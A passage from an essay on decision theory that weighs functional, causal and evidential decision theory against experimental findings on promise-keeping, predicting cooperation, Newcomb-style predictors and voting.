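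A selfish follower of FDT who knew that partners couldn't tell who would cheat would have promised and then cheated, as a follower of CDT would. So the 79% who kept their promises can't have been selfish people applying FDT with accurate beliefs. They might have applied it while mistakenly believing that their partners could tell. The cooperators' high guesses about what their partners expected are consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with guilt or with people's tendency to assume that others think as they do.

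### Promises that could not win trust

In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) had 216 participants in the Netherlands play the same trust game, but delivered only half of the deciders' messages. Everyone knew which messages had arrived. Deciders kept 59% of the promises that reached their partners and 39% of those that didn't. An undelivered promise can't affect whether the partner trusts the decider, so a selfish follower of FDT would have no reason to keep it.

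Cooperation fell from 59% to 39% among deciders who had made a promise when their message was not delivered, but it fell further, from 45% to 11%, among those who had made no promise. Having a message delivered therefore seems to have made people kinder whatever it said, perhaps because it made the partner feel less distant. The fall among those who had promised may not show that any of them were responding to having been predicted.

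Ismayilov and Potters at first took the 39% as evidence that people value keeping their word, since only 11% of those who hadn't promised cooperated when their message went undelivered. They later added a treatment in which messages couldn't contain promises, and people cooperated just as often on average. In the published version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015), they conclude that promises don't make people trustworthy and that cooperators are simply more likely to make them. This can't explain Vanberg's result, because the computer randomly chose which promisers got a new partner.

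In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) tested whether people keep promises when they don't need to win anyone's trust. Their three studies of promise-keeping and people's estimates of it had 4,453 participants. In one study, online workers could take 5 cents outright, or take 15 cents and promise to return 5 cents later. The researchers gave the 15 cents to everyone who promised and told them that nothing bad would happen if they kept it all. About 95% returned the 5 cents. When the researchers asked for the money back without requiring a promise, 74% returned it, and when they only made returning it an option, 33% did.

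When workers received $2 and promised to return $1, 89% of those who had understood the task kept the promise, though the amounts were tiny. Workers were just as sure to get the money if they were going to break the promise, so a selfish person following FDT would have had no reason to return the $1. Most who returned it said they did so because of norms or the agreement they had made.

But a bare promise doesn't always have this effect. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let deciders send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without messages. They take this mainly as support for guilt aversion, since a ready-made promise that nobody believes creates few expectations to disappoint.

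### Onlookers, habits and large prizes

Players who are anonymous to each other may still care what the experimenter thinks. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeats the trust game under a double-blind procedure designed to rule out this motive. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

People seem more likely to keep a promise when their partner would know they had broken it. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (Grubiak, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants could promise each other to choose £6 each over £10 for themselves and nothing for the other. To earn the right to choose, they had to finish a counting task. If they ran out of time, a computer picked one of the two options at random. Most promisers kept their word when the time limit was generous, but a significant number broke it when the task could end at any moment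 and their partner might therefore blame the computer. Even so, people cooperated more than they did without promises, and they didn't work slowly to leave the choice to the computer.

The excuse appeared only after the players had exchanged promises, so it couldn't have changed the predictions their partners made during that exchange. People who cheated only when they had an excuse were therefore probably protecting their image.

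Habit is harder to test, because a strong habit looks much like valuing one's word. A habit would presumably weaken as people get used to a setting where cheating has no consequences. In Vanberg's experiment, cooperation fell by about two percentage points per round, other things being equal, although players may also have become less generous after getting nothing from others. Time alone seems to matter less. Ederer and Schneider, in *Trust and Promises over Time*, found that communication, mostly promises, raised cooperation by about 50%, even when deciders chose three weeks later and outside the laboratory.

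Television game shows let researchers study promises when the prizes are much larger. On the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot that can be worth thousands of pounds. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing is therefore never worse for someone who cares only about the money. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied such a dilemma and, according to Woike and Kanngiesser, found that the size of the stakes had no effect on how often people kept promises.

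Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven found that game-show contestants who volunteered a promise cooperated more than those who promised because someone asked them to. Game shows are a poor test of FDT, though, because contestants who break a promise do so in front of an audience that includes people they know. A laboratory study, *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2017), found that partners were more likely to trust promises they had asked for, although deciders were no more likely to keep them.

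### A result that would favour FDT

Researchers have replaced the partner, changed what the partner expects, and stopped promises from reaching the partner. None of the experiments described here varied how well the partner could predict the individual promiser while holding everything else constant. Testing the argument for FDT requires that comparison, because guilt, habit and valuing one's word can each produce a high rate of kept promises in people who don't follow FDT.

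An experimenter could make the comparison by having a judge decide which promisers get to play Charness and Dufwenberg's original game. In one group, the judge would watch each promiser and choose those who seemed likely to cooperate. In the other, the judge would draw lots. The chosen promisers would know how they had been selected, but their partners would know only that the chance of cooperation was, say, 80%. Promisers in both groups would then have made the same promise to someone with the same expectations, so guilt, habit and valuing one's word would lead them to cooperate equally often. Only people who reasoned that their choice had affected whether they got to play would cooperate more in the group the judge had watched.

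Promisers who reasoned this way should also consider the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge identifies cooperators and cheats correctly with the same probability, q, and those turned away get $5. A policy of cooperating is then worth 5 + 5q, and a policy of cheating is worth 5 + 9(1 − q). Cooperating is better only if q is above 9/14, or about 64%. A selfish follower of FDT would therefore cheat if the judge was right 60% of the time but cooperate if the figure was 70%.

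## How well do people predict one another, and does the prediction depend on the decision?

Whether a selfish follower of FDT should keep a promise can depend on whether the person judging her is right 60% or 70% of the time. Researchers have measured how accurately ordinary people judge strangers. But FDT also requires the judgement to depend on the decision, so that someone who was going to decide differently would have come across differently. An accurate judgement may not depend on the decision in this way.

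### Guessing who will cooperate

In a 1993 experiment, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk for half an hour in groups of three. The participants knew that each of them would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They chose in private and predicted what the others would choose.

Participants cooperated 74% of the time. When they predicted that someone would cooperate, they were right 81% of the time, compared with 74% for random predictions. When they predicted that someone would defect, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 26% for random predictions.

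The participants had a real but modest ability to predict one another's choices. Their predictions were right about 76% of the time. Someone who predicted that everybody would cooperate would have been right almost as often, but would never have identified a defector.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) later ran three new studies with similar methods and reanalysed the data from every replication they knew of. They confirmed that people can predict each other's choices after a brief conversation, even when the other person has an incentive to deceive them. That incentive makes the finding more relevant to everyday life, where cheats also try to look honest.

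But people may need to know what they are trying to predict. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, participants chatted before they learned about the prisoner's dilemma. Neither the participants nor outsiders, some of whom knew which game was coming, could pick out the defectors.

During the small talk, nobody was deciding what to do in the game yet, so partners could judge only one another's general character. In the 1993 experiment, participants knew about the game and may already have been making up their minds. If people predict well only in the 1993 setting, they are probably picking up something about the decision itself, as the argument for FDT requires. However, one failed attempt is weak evidence for this, and people who know about a game can also learn a lot by asking each other what they plan to do.

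Other researchers have left out the conversation. For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed students just before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Raters around the world then guessed what each student would do in the first round. Some raters saw the video, some saw a photo, some learned only the student's gender, and some got none of these. All the raters then learned what the student had done and guessed again for the second round. Both sets of guesses beat chance. Unlike her gender, a student's expression just before choosing might reflect what she was about to do.

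People can also make accurate predictions without telling individuals apart. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared four games that differed only in how much two cooperators earned. Cooperation rose with those earnings, from 23% of people in the lowest-paying game to 60% in the highest. Participants' expectations closely followed the actual rates. But someone who correctly expects 60% of people to cooperate may have no idea which 60%. If she decides whom to trust on that basis, she will trust cheats as often as honest people, so her accuracy will give nobody a reason to be honest.

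### How large a temptation is worth resisting?

The 1993 experiment provides enough information to estimate p and r, the chances that other people trust a faithful person and a faithless one. The participants made 198 choices, which divide as follows:

| | Partner predicted cooperation | Partner predicted defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 130 | 16 |
| Defected | 31 | 21 |

If participants had trusted exactly those people they expected to cooperate, they would have trusted 130 of the 146 cooperators (p = 89%) and 31 of the 52 defectors (r = 60%).

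Faithful people do better on average when p(B − c) > rB, where p and r are the probabilities that a faithful and an unfaithful person will be trusted, B is the value of being trusted, and c is the cost of keeping faith. If people judge one another as well as the 1993 participants did, c has to be less than 33% of B. The hitchhiker's fare is far below this limit, and so is the 11% that Joe gives up by promising never to leave Kate. But cooperating in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game costs 44% of the benefit, and repaying the van loan costs 80%, so faithful people would not do better on average in either case.

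They also wouldn't make cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma itself, at least with the scores used earlier. Suppose each player cooperates with the people she trusts and defects against the rest. A cooperator gets 3 from a partner who trusts her and 0 from one who doesn't, so she averages 0.89 × 3 = 2.7. A defector gets 5 or 1 in the same two cases, so she averages 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 1 = 3.4.

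Someone's earlier choices may predict their behavior better than a conversation with them does. In an experiment Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas, followed by a version of Newcomb's problem. They found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. If a lender were this good at telling faithful borrowers from faithless ones, p would be 70% and r would be 29%, and it would be worth resisting temptations of up to 59% of the benefit. Neal warns that the rule's true accuracy was probably lower, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people they tested it on.

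### Which cues depend on the decision?

All these calculations assume that a person can affect the difference between p and r by deciding to be faithful. Whether that is true depends on what the judgement is based on.

Sjölander uses a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem to distinguish two predictors. One might know only the chooser's age, sex and education, which were in place before she adopted a decision theory. The other might also observe her eye movements, body language and brain activity, which her decision theory could affect. If she had adopted a different theory, the second predictor might have noticed, but the first would have made the same forecast.

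Everyday judgements draw on a mixture of such cues:

| What the judgement rests on | Would it have been different if she had been going to decide differently? |
|---|---|
| Her face, age or nationality | No |
| Her past conduct | Partly, if she decided those earlier cases in the same way |
| Her hesitation when asked for a promise | Often, unless something else caused it, such as a bad night's sleep |
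| A friend's attempt to think through her reasons | Mostly, if the friend understands them |

Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that older contestants on the game show *Golden Balls* were more likely to cooperate by splitting the jackpot. A contestant facing an older opponent therefore has some reason to trust him. But the opponent would be just as old if he were about to steal the jackpot, so his age gives him no reason to split it.

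Burton-Chellew and West also found that contestants who had told a certain kind of lie earlier in the show received less cooperation from their opponents at the end. The opponent might be responding to how the contestant makes decisions, if the same way of deciding leads him both to lie and to steal. But the contestant may treat lying as part of the game and never be willing to steal, in which case the lie would make his opponent trust him less regardless of what he was going to do in the final round.

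A university degree is harder to classify. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) investigated whether learning economists' model of self-interest makes people behave more selfishly. If it does, and people are wary of economics graduates as a result, a graduate who keeps her promises will still face suspicion. Her degree may have influenced how she decides today, but the reverse is impossible.

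Neal makes the same point with a new version of the smoking lesion problem. Everyone in this version wants to smoke, and the lesion affects which decision theory people follow. People with the lesion tend to get cancer, and they also tend to follow CDT and therefore smoke. A person's reasoning is good evidence about her health, but reasoning differently wouldn't remove the lesion, so Neal thinks FDT should still recommend smoking. A correlation between someone's reasoning and how others treat her is therefore not enough for FDT, because the treatment must also depend on the reasoning.

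### The share that counts

The condition for keeping faith can take account of this. Let k be the share of the difference between p and r that depends on the person's decision. If a faithful person had been going to cheat, her chance of being trusted would have been p − k(p − r) instead of p. This equals r, the chance other cheats have, when k is 1, and remains p when k is 0.

Under FDT, she compares these two values:

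- **Keep faith:** p(B − c) = pB − pc
- **Break faith:** [p − k(p − r)]B = pB − k(p − r)B

Keeping faith is better when:

**k(p − r)B > pc**

The left side is the trust she would have lost by being a cheat, multiplied by what trust is worth. The right side is what she gives up, on average, by keeping her word. When k is 1, this is the same as the original condition. CDT sets k to 0 because it treats other people's trust as already fixed when she decides. The left side is then zero, so breaking her word is better whenever keeping it means giving anything up.

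In Joe's case, p is 0.8, r is 0.4, B is 112.5 and c is 12.5. The left side is k × 0.4 × 112.5 = 45k and the right side is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, so Joe should keep his promise if k is above about 0.22, meaning that more than about 22% of Kate's ability to tell faithful suitors from faithless ones depends on what he would decide. He should not keep it if she relies almost entirely on his age and his parents' marriage.

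Kate may be an unusually good judge. With the accuracy of the 1993 participants, the required values of k are higher:

| | Cost of keeping faith, as a share of the benefit | k must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| Joe | 11% | 0.34 |
| Decider in the trust game | 44% | No value is high enough |
| Borrower with the van | 80% | No value is high enough |

The hitchhiker should pay even if almost all of the driver's accuracy comes from irrelevant cues. This is one reason her case is so persuasive, but it also makes the case a poor guide to ordinary promises.

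The experiments on predicting cooperation don't measure the size of k, because participants chose for themselves whether to cooperate. Cooperators may have differed from defectors in looks, manners and upbringing, as well as in their decisions. An experimenter could remove these differences by randomly assigning people to cooperate or defect, and paying them for seeming trustworthy. If partners could still tell the two groups apart, they would have to be responding to what people intended to do.

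Psychologists use random assignment in this way to study lie detection, and the judges usually do only slightly better than chance. This suggests people's faces and voices reveal little about their present intentions. It doesn't show that k is small for judges who know someone well, because an instruction to lie can't change how the person has behaved over the years. A friend who relies on that behaviour may be responding to how the person makes decisions.

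### Do realistic predictors count?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues in effect that k is zero for most realistic predictors. FDT's case for one-boxing assumes that the predictor runs, or at least represents, the same procedure as the person choosing, but a predictor can be accurate without doing either. It might know only where the person comes from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or it might know how she behaved in the past. It might also have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box behind.

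MacAskill thinks FDT should treat such forecasts as mere statistical correlations, like the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes against the great majority of possible predictors. He considers this a serious objection to FDT because Newcomb's problem was supposed to be the leading example of its advantage over CDT.

A defender of FDT could say that the predictor's procedure only has to be similar to the person's. That doesn't help with the Scots, since looking up someone's nationality is nothing like deciding how many boxes to take. The defender could also say that the forecast depends on the decision in some looser sense, but FDT has no settled account of when one thing depends on another in that sense. Otherwise, the defender has to accept that people should take both boxes in these cases. MacAskill objects that the original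 appeal of taking one box didn't seem to come from any assumption about how the predictor works.

This last objection is weaker than the others. Many people are drawn to one-boxing because they picture a predictor with deep insight into their minds, and they might well change their answer if they learned that it had only looked at their passports. MacAskill's examples are more damaging to the argument from everyday life. That argument relies on people constantly forming expectations of one another, but many of these expectations rest on accents, clothes and postcodes, so it would be a mistake to count them all as evidence for FDT.

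MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose a physical condition in a person's brain tends to make her take one box and also directly causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this like the lesion case and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines her brain, sees that the condition will lead her to take one box, and therefore puts the money in the opaque box. FDT's defenders presumably want to recommend one-boxing here. But we can imagine a long series of cases in which the examiner at first barely understands what he is doing and then understands slightly more each time. MacAskill finds it implausible that somewhere in the series a tiny change in the examiner's understanding should reverse what it is rational to do.

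The strength of this objection depends on whether k itself jumps. A small change can reverse the recommendation of any theory that compares expected values. EDT, for example, recommends two boxes when the predictor's accuracy is 50.04% and one box when it is 50.06%. This is harmless because the two choices are worth almost the same near the switch. FDT's recommendation could switch just as harmlessly if k rose gradually as the examiner came to understand more. In Joe's case, faithfulness is better by 45k − 10, which is −0.55 when k is 0.21 and 0.35 when k is 0.23, so he would lose little by choosing wrongly at either value.

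If running the person's procedure is instead all or nothing for the examiner, k will jump from 0 to some much higher value, and the value of taking one box will jump with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the link between predictor and person, which suggests that k is a matter of degree. But they don't explain how to measure k, and without a measure, a defender of FDT can say that its advice changes smoothly but can't say where it changes.

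### A pragmatic version of FDT

Some defenders of FDT accept that its advice changes with the predictor, and argue that it should. In a pragmatic version of the theory from 2026, a person starts with the choice that CDT recommends. She then looks for ordinary evidence that her way of deciding matches some process elsewhere, such as the predictor's reasoning. This evidence includes the predictor's track record and, ideally, randomised trials that could show whether the predictor responds to her decision or to something like a gene. She departs from CDT's recommendation only if acting on the match has a higher expected value, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.

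This avoids the puzzle about whether two calculators with different symbols are "really" running the same procedure. It is enough that someone can translate one calculator's outputs into the other's and use the translation.

The advice changes more than once as the predictor improves. She should take both boxes if the predictor knows only her nationality, since no decision of hers would have made her Scottish. She should take one box if the predictor simulates her thinking, unless she is clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation. In that case, she should take one box in the simulation and both in reality. On this view, these changes are not a flaw, because they reflect real differences in what her way of deciding can influence.

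Shrewd human judges fall between the nationality predictor and the simulation because they respond to how a person makes decisions, but only roughly. Ideally, the person would convey that she will take one box if the judge is sharp enough to see that she will, and both boxes otherwise. She would find such a complicated message hard to convey, except perhaps to someone who knows her well. Under the pragmatic version, she should therefore usually take both boxes, and the judge will usually foresee this.

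This is a major concession, because the predictors in the argument from everyday life are shrewd humans at best. Soares's case against CDT relied on interviewers, business partners and prospective flatmates. If FDT and CDT usually recommend the same actions when dealing with people like these, how we deal with them can't show that we follow FDT. People who stay loyal to such judges even when it leaves them worse off would be acting against both theories, and something else, such as a sense of honour, would have to explain their loyalty.

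The concession may go further than the pragmatic rule justifies. Suppose a person thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full if the judge isn't responding to her decision. Under CDT, taking both boxes is then worth $501,000. Let m be the chance that the judge is responding to her decision and will have filled the box if she takes only one. Taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $500,000, which is more than $501,000 whenever m is above 0.2%, so she should apparently take one box against a judge with any real insight.

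The advice to take both boxes makes more sense when the amounts in the boxes are closer. If the sure box held $400,000 instead of $1,000, m would have to be above 80%. Ordinary bargains such as loans resemble this case more than the standard Newcomb's problem. The concession is therefore reasonable for many everyday dealings, but not when a small sacrifice wins a very large benefit.

### A predictor who knows only your group

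Neal describes in detail how someone with enough money and few scruples could set up Newcomb's problem today. His predictor groups people by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It must first find out how often the members of each group take one box. Asking them wouldn't be reliable, since people often don't do what they say they would, so the predictor instead deceives an early set of participants into believing that its forecasts are already accurate and watches what they choose.

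One of Neal's examples has only two groups. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one.

| | Share of the population | Members who take one box | Members who find the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Smaller group | 20% | 55% | 100% |

These forecasts are right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. One-boxers therefore average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000, which looks like a strong argument for taking one box.

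Within each group, however, two-boxers do better by $1,000. Everyone in the smaller group finds the million, so its one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and its two-boxers with $1,001,000. In the larger group, one-boxers average about $139,000 and two-boxers about $140,000. One-boxers are richer overall only because most of them belong to the smaller group. No one can join that group by taking one box, so k is zero even though the predictor is 77% accurate.

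Neal concludes that people should take both boxes here, and he doubts that FDT's defenders have a good response. Unlike the predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, Neal's has no accurate model of the person from which to reason about what she will do. If FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, its followers will end up poorer on average than people who take one. One-boxers have long taunted followers of CDT with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", and Neal points out that they could now ask followers of FDT the same question with equal force.

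FDT might instead recommend taking one box, because the forecasts came from the choices of earlier participants who had their own decision procedures. A follower of FDT would then have to assume that if her procedure gave a different output, theirs would have too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". This assumption would be more reasonable if the earlier participants reasoned very much as she does, but belonging to the same broad group is weak evidence of that.

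The better reply for defenders of FDT is to accept the advice to take both boxes and explain that FDT's followers aren't rich because the predictor rewarded people for belonging to a group, which no decision could have changed. This is a good answer, but it closely resembles the one followers of CDT have always given about the original problem. Defenders of FDT then can't treat higher average winnings as sufficient proof that a theory is right. They also have to show that the winnings depended on how people decided, and everyday comparisons between honest and dishonest people seldom show this.

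Lenders who use credit scores are quite like the predictor in Neal's example, since they sort applicants by characteristics that have correlated with repayment in the past. But a woman wondering whether her sister will repay a loan may instead imagine the sister's reasons for and against repaying, and her conclusion could change if those reasons led the sister to a different choice. Neal allows that FDT might have an advantage over CDT when a prediction is too detailed to count as sorting people into groups but not detailed enough to create a conscious simulation. Close friends and relatives may be the best everyday candidates for making such predictions.

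### Does everyday prediction favour EDT?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't need k. When a follower of EDT considers an act, she takes account of everything the act is evidence for, whether the connection comes from a face, a nationality or a model of her reasoning. Topper places FDT between EDT, under which an agent revises her picture of the world a great deal for each act she considers, and CDT, under which she revises it as little as possible. Topper adds that EDT is attractive in practice because correlations are much easier to discover than causes.

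Under EDT, a person facing Neal's group predictor should take one box as long as her choice is evidence of the forecast. It can be evidence even if she knows which group she is in, because her choice is a sign of how the group's members tend to choose. But if she also knows how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for her group, her choice is no further evidence of what is in the opaque box, and she should take both. The predictor can keep people from knowing this much by not revealing the groups it uses, or by choosing groups that people know little about.

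If the evidence from everyday life is only that trustworthy people do better with the people who judge them, it favours EDT at least as much as FDT. A job candidate's boldness is evidence that she has come across well, and EDT lets her act on that evidence whether the interviewer was reading her intentions or responding to the shape of her jaw.

Shafir and Tversky's experiment suggests how people respond to a correlation alone. They told participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their final choice. According to the instructions, 92% of the people who took only the second box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took only the second box. They were told only that the program had looked for a pattern in their preferences, not that it had modelled their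 reasoning, so their choices fit EDT at least as well as FDT. But Neal points out that only about a dollar was at stake and that participants spent little time deciding, so the result may not reveal much about how they would make an important choice.

EDT also has drawbacks as an account of ordinary practice. In its simplest form, it implies that people should give up harmless pleasures in cases like the smoking lesion, and few would accept that advice once they understood that the pleasure and the harm only share a cause. The tickle defence avoids this result, but it also applies to a nervous candidate who notices her own shaking hands, and then EDT no longer gives her a reason to be bold. EDT and CDT therefore disagree in fewer everyday cases as people learn more about themselves.

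EDT is even less help with promises, because the person deciding whether to keep one usually knows, like the rescued hitchhiker, that others have already trusted her. Of the three theories, only FDT can recommend keeping a promise purely because of a prediction she has already benefited from. Interviews and other situations in which people don't yet know how others have judged them may favour EDT, but EDT agrees with CDT that Clara should keep the plumber's $150 if she would feel no guilt.

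## Do people who think alike in effect choose together?

People often predict others by asking what they would do themselves. A driver who thinks of leaving a concert early to beat the traffic may realise that everyone else has had the same idea. If other people reason as she does, her choice is evidence of theirs, although it has no effect on them. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons as she does, as each twin should in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Defenders of FDT often apply this idea to voting, where thousands of strangers face nearly the same choice on the same day.

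### One vote or a thousand

Yudkowsky, in *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, imagines a regional election in which Kodos beats Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. One of Kang's supporters stayed home because voting would have taken her an hour of research and an hour of driving. Her vote alone would not have changed the result, since Kang lost by 613 votes. But suppose that other supporters stayed home for the same reasons, and that all of them would have voted if this reasoning had favored voting.

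| Supporters who decide alike | Kang's votes | Result for Kang | Hours they spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,221 | Loses by 612 | 2 |
| 300 | 50,520 | Loses by 313 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 51,220 | Wins by 387 | 2,000 |

A group of 1,000 would reverse the result, but a group of 300 would spend 600 hours and still lose. FDT, like CDT, therefore recommends that the 300 stay at home.

The larger group also has to count every member's costs. If two hours are worth $40 to each of its 1,000 members, voting costs the group $40,000. Suppose a member cares equally about everyone in the region and thinks Kang would make each of its 200,000 people 10 cents better off. The total benefit is $20,000, far more than her own $40 but only half the group's cost, so they should all stay at home. If Kang would make each person $1 better off, they should all vote. She would be wrong to credit her decision with 1,000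 votes but count only one trip to the polling place. A selfish member can leave out the others' costs as long as she also leaves out their benefits.

In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky argues that if 900 people decide by the same algorithm, we should imagine them all changing their minds together, because it makes no sense to imagine one of them getting a different answer from the rest. He compares this to supposing, falsely, that 91 is a prime number. Anyone who supposes this should at least suppose that 91 is prime in every calculation. The argument is good for people who run the same algorithm, but Yudkowsky grants that no two voters do exactly that.

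Yudkowsky also finds CDT's view of elections odd, because it implies that each of Kang's voters swung the election if Kang wins by 8,001 votes to 8,000, but that nobody's vote made a difference if the count is 8,003 to 8,000. This would be a strange way to assign responsibility afterwards, but voters don't know the count when they decide, and CDT requires them only to estimate the chance that their vote will matter.

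### The causal case for voting

A small chance of deciding an election can be worth a lot when the stakes are high. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites an estimate by Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan that a voter in a closely contested state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $50 better off, or $15 billion in all. A vote is then worth $1,500 to someone who cares equally about all of them, but a two-thousandth of a cent to someone who cares only about her own $50.

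A causal decision theorist can also count the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty and the approval of friends as reasons to vote. These are the most plausible causal reasons where the result is nearly certain, as in New Jersey in 2020, when forecasters gave Joe Biden well over a 99% chance of winning the state.

Groups of like-minded voters don't know the count in advance either. According to *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, they should vote if their chance of swinging the election is worth more than their combined effort. Suppose that, without the group's votes, Kang is equally likely to finish anywhere from 5,000 votes behind to 5,000 ahead. One extra vote has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning defeat into victory, and 1,000 extra votes have about a 1 in 10 chance. A group of 1,000 is about 1,000 times as likely as one voter to change the result, but voting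 also takes 1,000 times the effort. A voter who cares about everyone will therefore make the same choice under CDT and FDT.

CDT and FDT differ on whether selfish voters should vote. If Kang's victory is worth $500 to a selfish voter, her vote is worth 5 cents under CDT and $50 under FDT. If voting takes two hours that she values at $40, it is worthwhile only under FDT. The theories can also differ when the margin is predictable, because a group of like-minded voters larger than the margin can change the result, while a single vote has almost no chance of doing so.

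*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that EDT gives even a voter in a safe state like New Jersey a reason to vote, since her vote is evidence that similar people in close states are voting too. FDT needn't give her one. Such people would do better to vote only where the result might be close, since those in New Jersey could then skip the trip. Under FDT, she should vote only if people like her decide so crudely that those in close states would stay home whenever she did.

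### Who counts as "people like you"?

Critics object that nobody can say who belongs to a voter's group. Suppose Nora prefers Kang but isn't sure that voting is worth two hours of her time. Her group could reasonably be the Kang supporters who are hesitating for this reason. If there are 1,000 of them, she should vote, because together they would win the election. But her doubts about the two hours have nothing to do with Kang, so her group could just as reasonably include everyone who has the same doubts. If that means 1,000 supporters of Kang and 1,000 supporters of Kodos, their votes would cancel out and she should stay at home.

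Yudkowsky treats the question as open. He suggests that whether to vote and whom to vote for may be separate decisions, which connect a person to groups of different sizes. Another possibility is that people who vote because of decision theory reason like almost nobody else. A more hopeful one is that the theory only removes an objection to voting, and these voters still decide on the same grounds as other people.

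*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers a related worry, that whatever brings out one candidate's supporters will also bring out the other's. It replies that the two effects are unlikely to be exactly equal. That is true, but the effect could be larger on the other candidate's supporters. If 1,200 supporters of Kodos share Nora's doubts, her group would help Kodos by voting.

People can behave alike without in effect choosing together. An imaginary journalist in *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* observes that millions of people buy milk when they run out, without anyone coordinating them. But a shopper who decides to go without milk this week has no reason to expect the others to do the same. They buy milk because they have run out themselves, and would do so whatever she decided. Many voters may likewise act the same way whatever any other voter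 decides.

EDT doesn't require Nora to identify her group, only that her vote be evidence about other votes. Yudkowsky doubts that it is much evidence, because by election day she has already seen how many people like her voted in the past. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that past results may instead show how closely her choices match other people's. It also accepts the odd consequence that, under EDT, someone who votes more or less at random and has always picked the loser should vote for the candidate she thinks is worse. FDT avoids this consequence as long as other people's votes don't depend on how she decides.

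### Treating a vote as a sign

Some people seem to treat their own votes as linked to other people's. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. In their first experiment, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercising. Between the two trials, according to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes, the researchers told the students that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with better health and a longer life. Half the students learned that people with the healthier type can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and the other half learned the opposite. In the second trial, most students changed how long they kept their arm in the water in the direction that suggested a healthy heart.

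In the second experiment, participants imagined that they supported one of two parties, each with 4 million supporters. There were also 4 million independents. Some participants read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out at the higher rate would win. The second group was more likely to say that they would vote and to think that their decision would affect other supporters of their party.

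One vote among millions is very unlikely to decide the election in either story, so that chance gives a follower of CDT little reason to treat the two stories differently. Both EDT and FDT can explain the difference, because voting in the second story may be correlated with the high turnout that the party needs.

The cold-water experiment is more useful for telling EDT and FDT apart. A person's type of heart, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't depend on what she decides, so FDT gives her no reason to keep her arm in the water. Only the simplest form of EDT gives her one. If the same way of thinking produced both results, people were responding to good signs of any kind, whether or not shared reasoning produced those signs. The voting result is also weaker evidence about behaviour, because it records what people said they would do in an imaginary country.

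### When the other player's choice is unknown

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky report how people chose in the prisoner's dilemmas that came before their version of Newcomb's problem. Each was a one-shot game with a different person. In some games, players learned the other person's choice before making their own. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* explains that the researchers presented this information as a bonus that the player had been randomly picked to receive.

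*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) reports that players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 72 students who each played 150 rounds without knowing that their opponents didn't exist.

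| Share of choices that were cooperative | Other player defected | Other player cooperated | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Xin and colleagues | 20% | 30% | 36% |

The effect was much smaller in the newer experiment, and it doesn't always appear. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists the results of seven such games, and only four show that people cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's choice.

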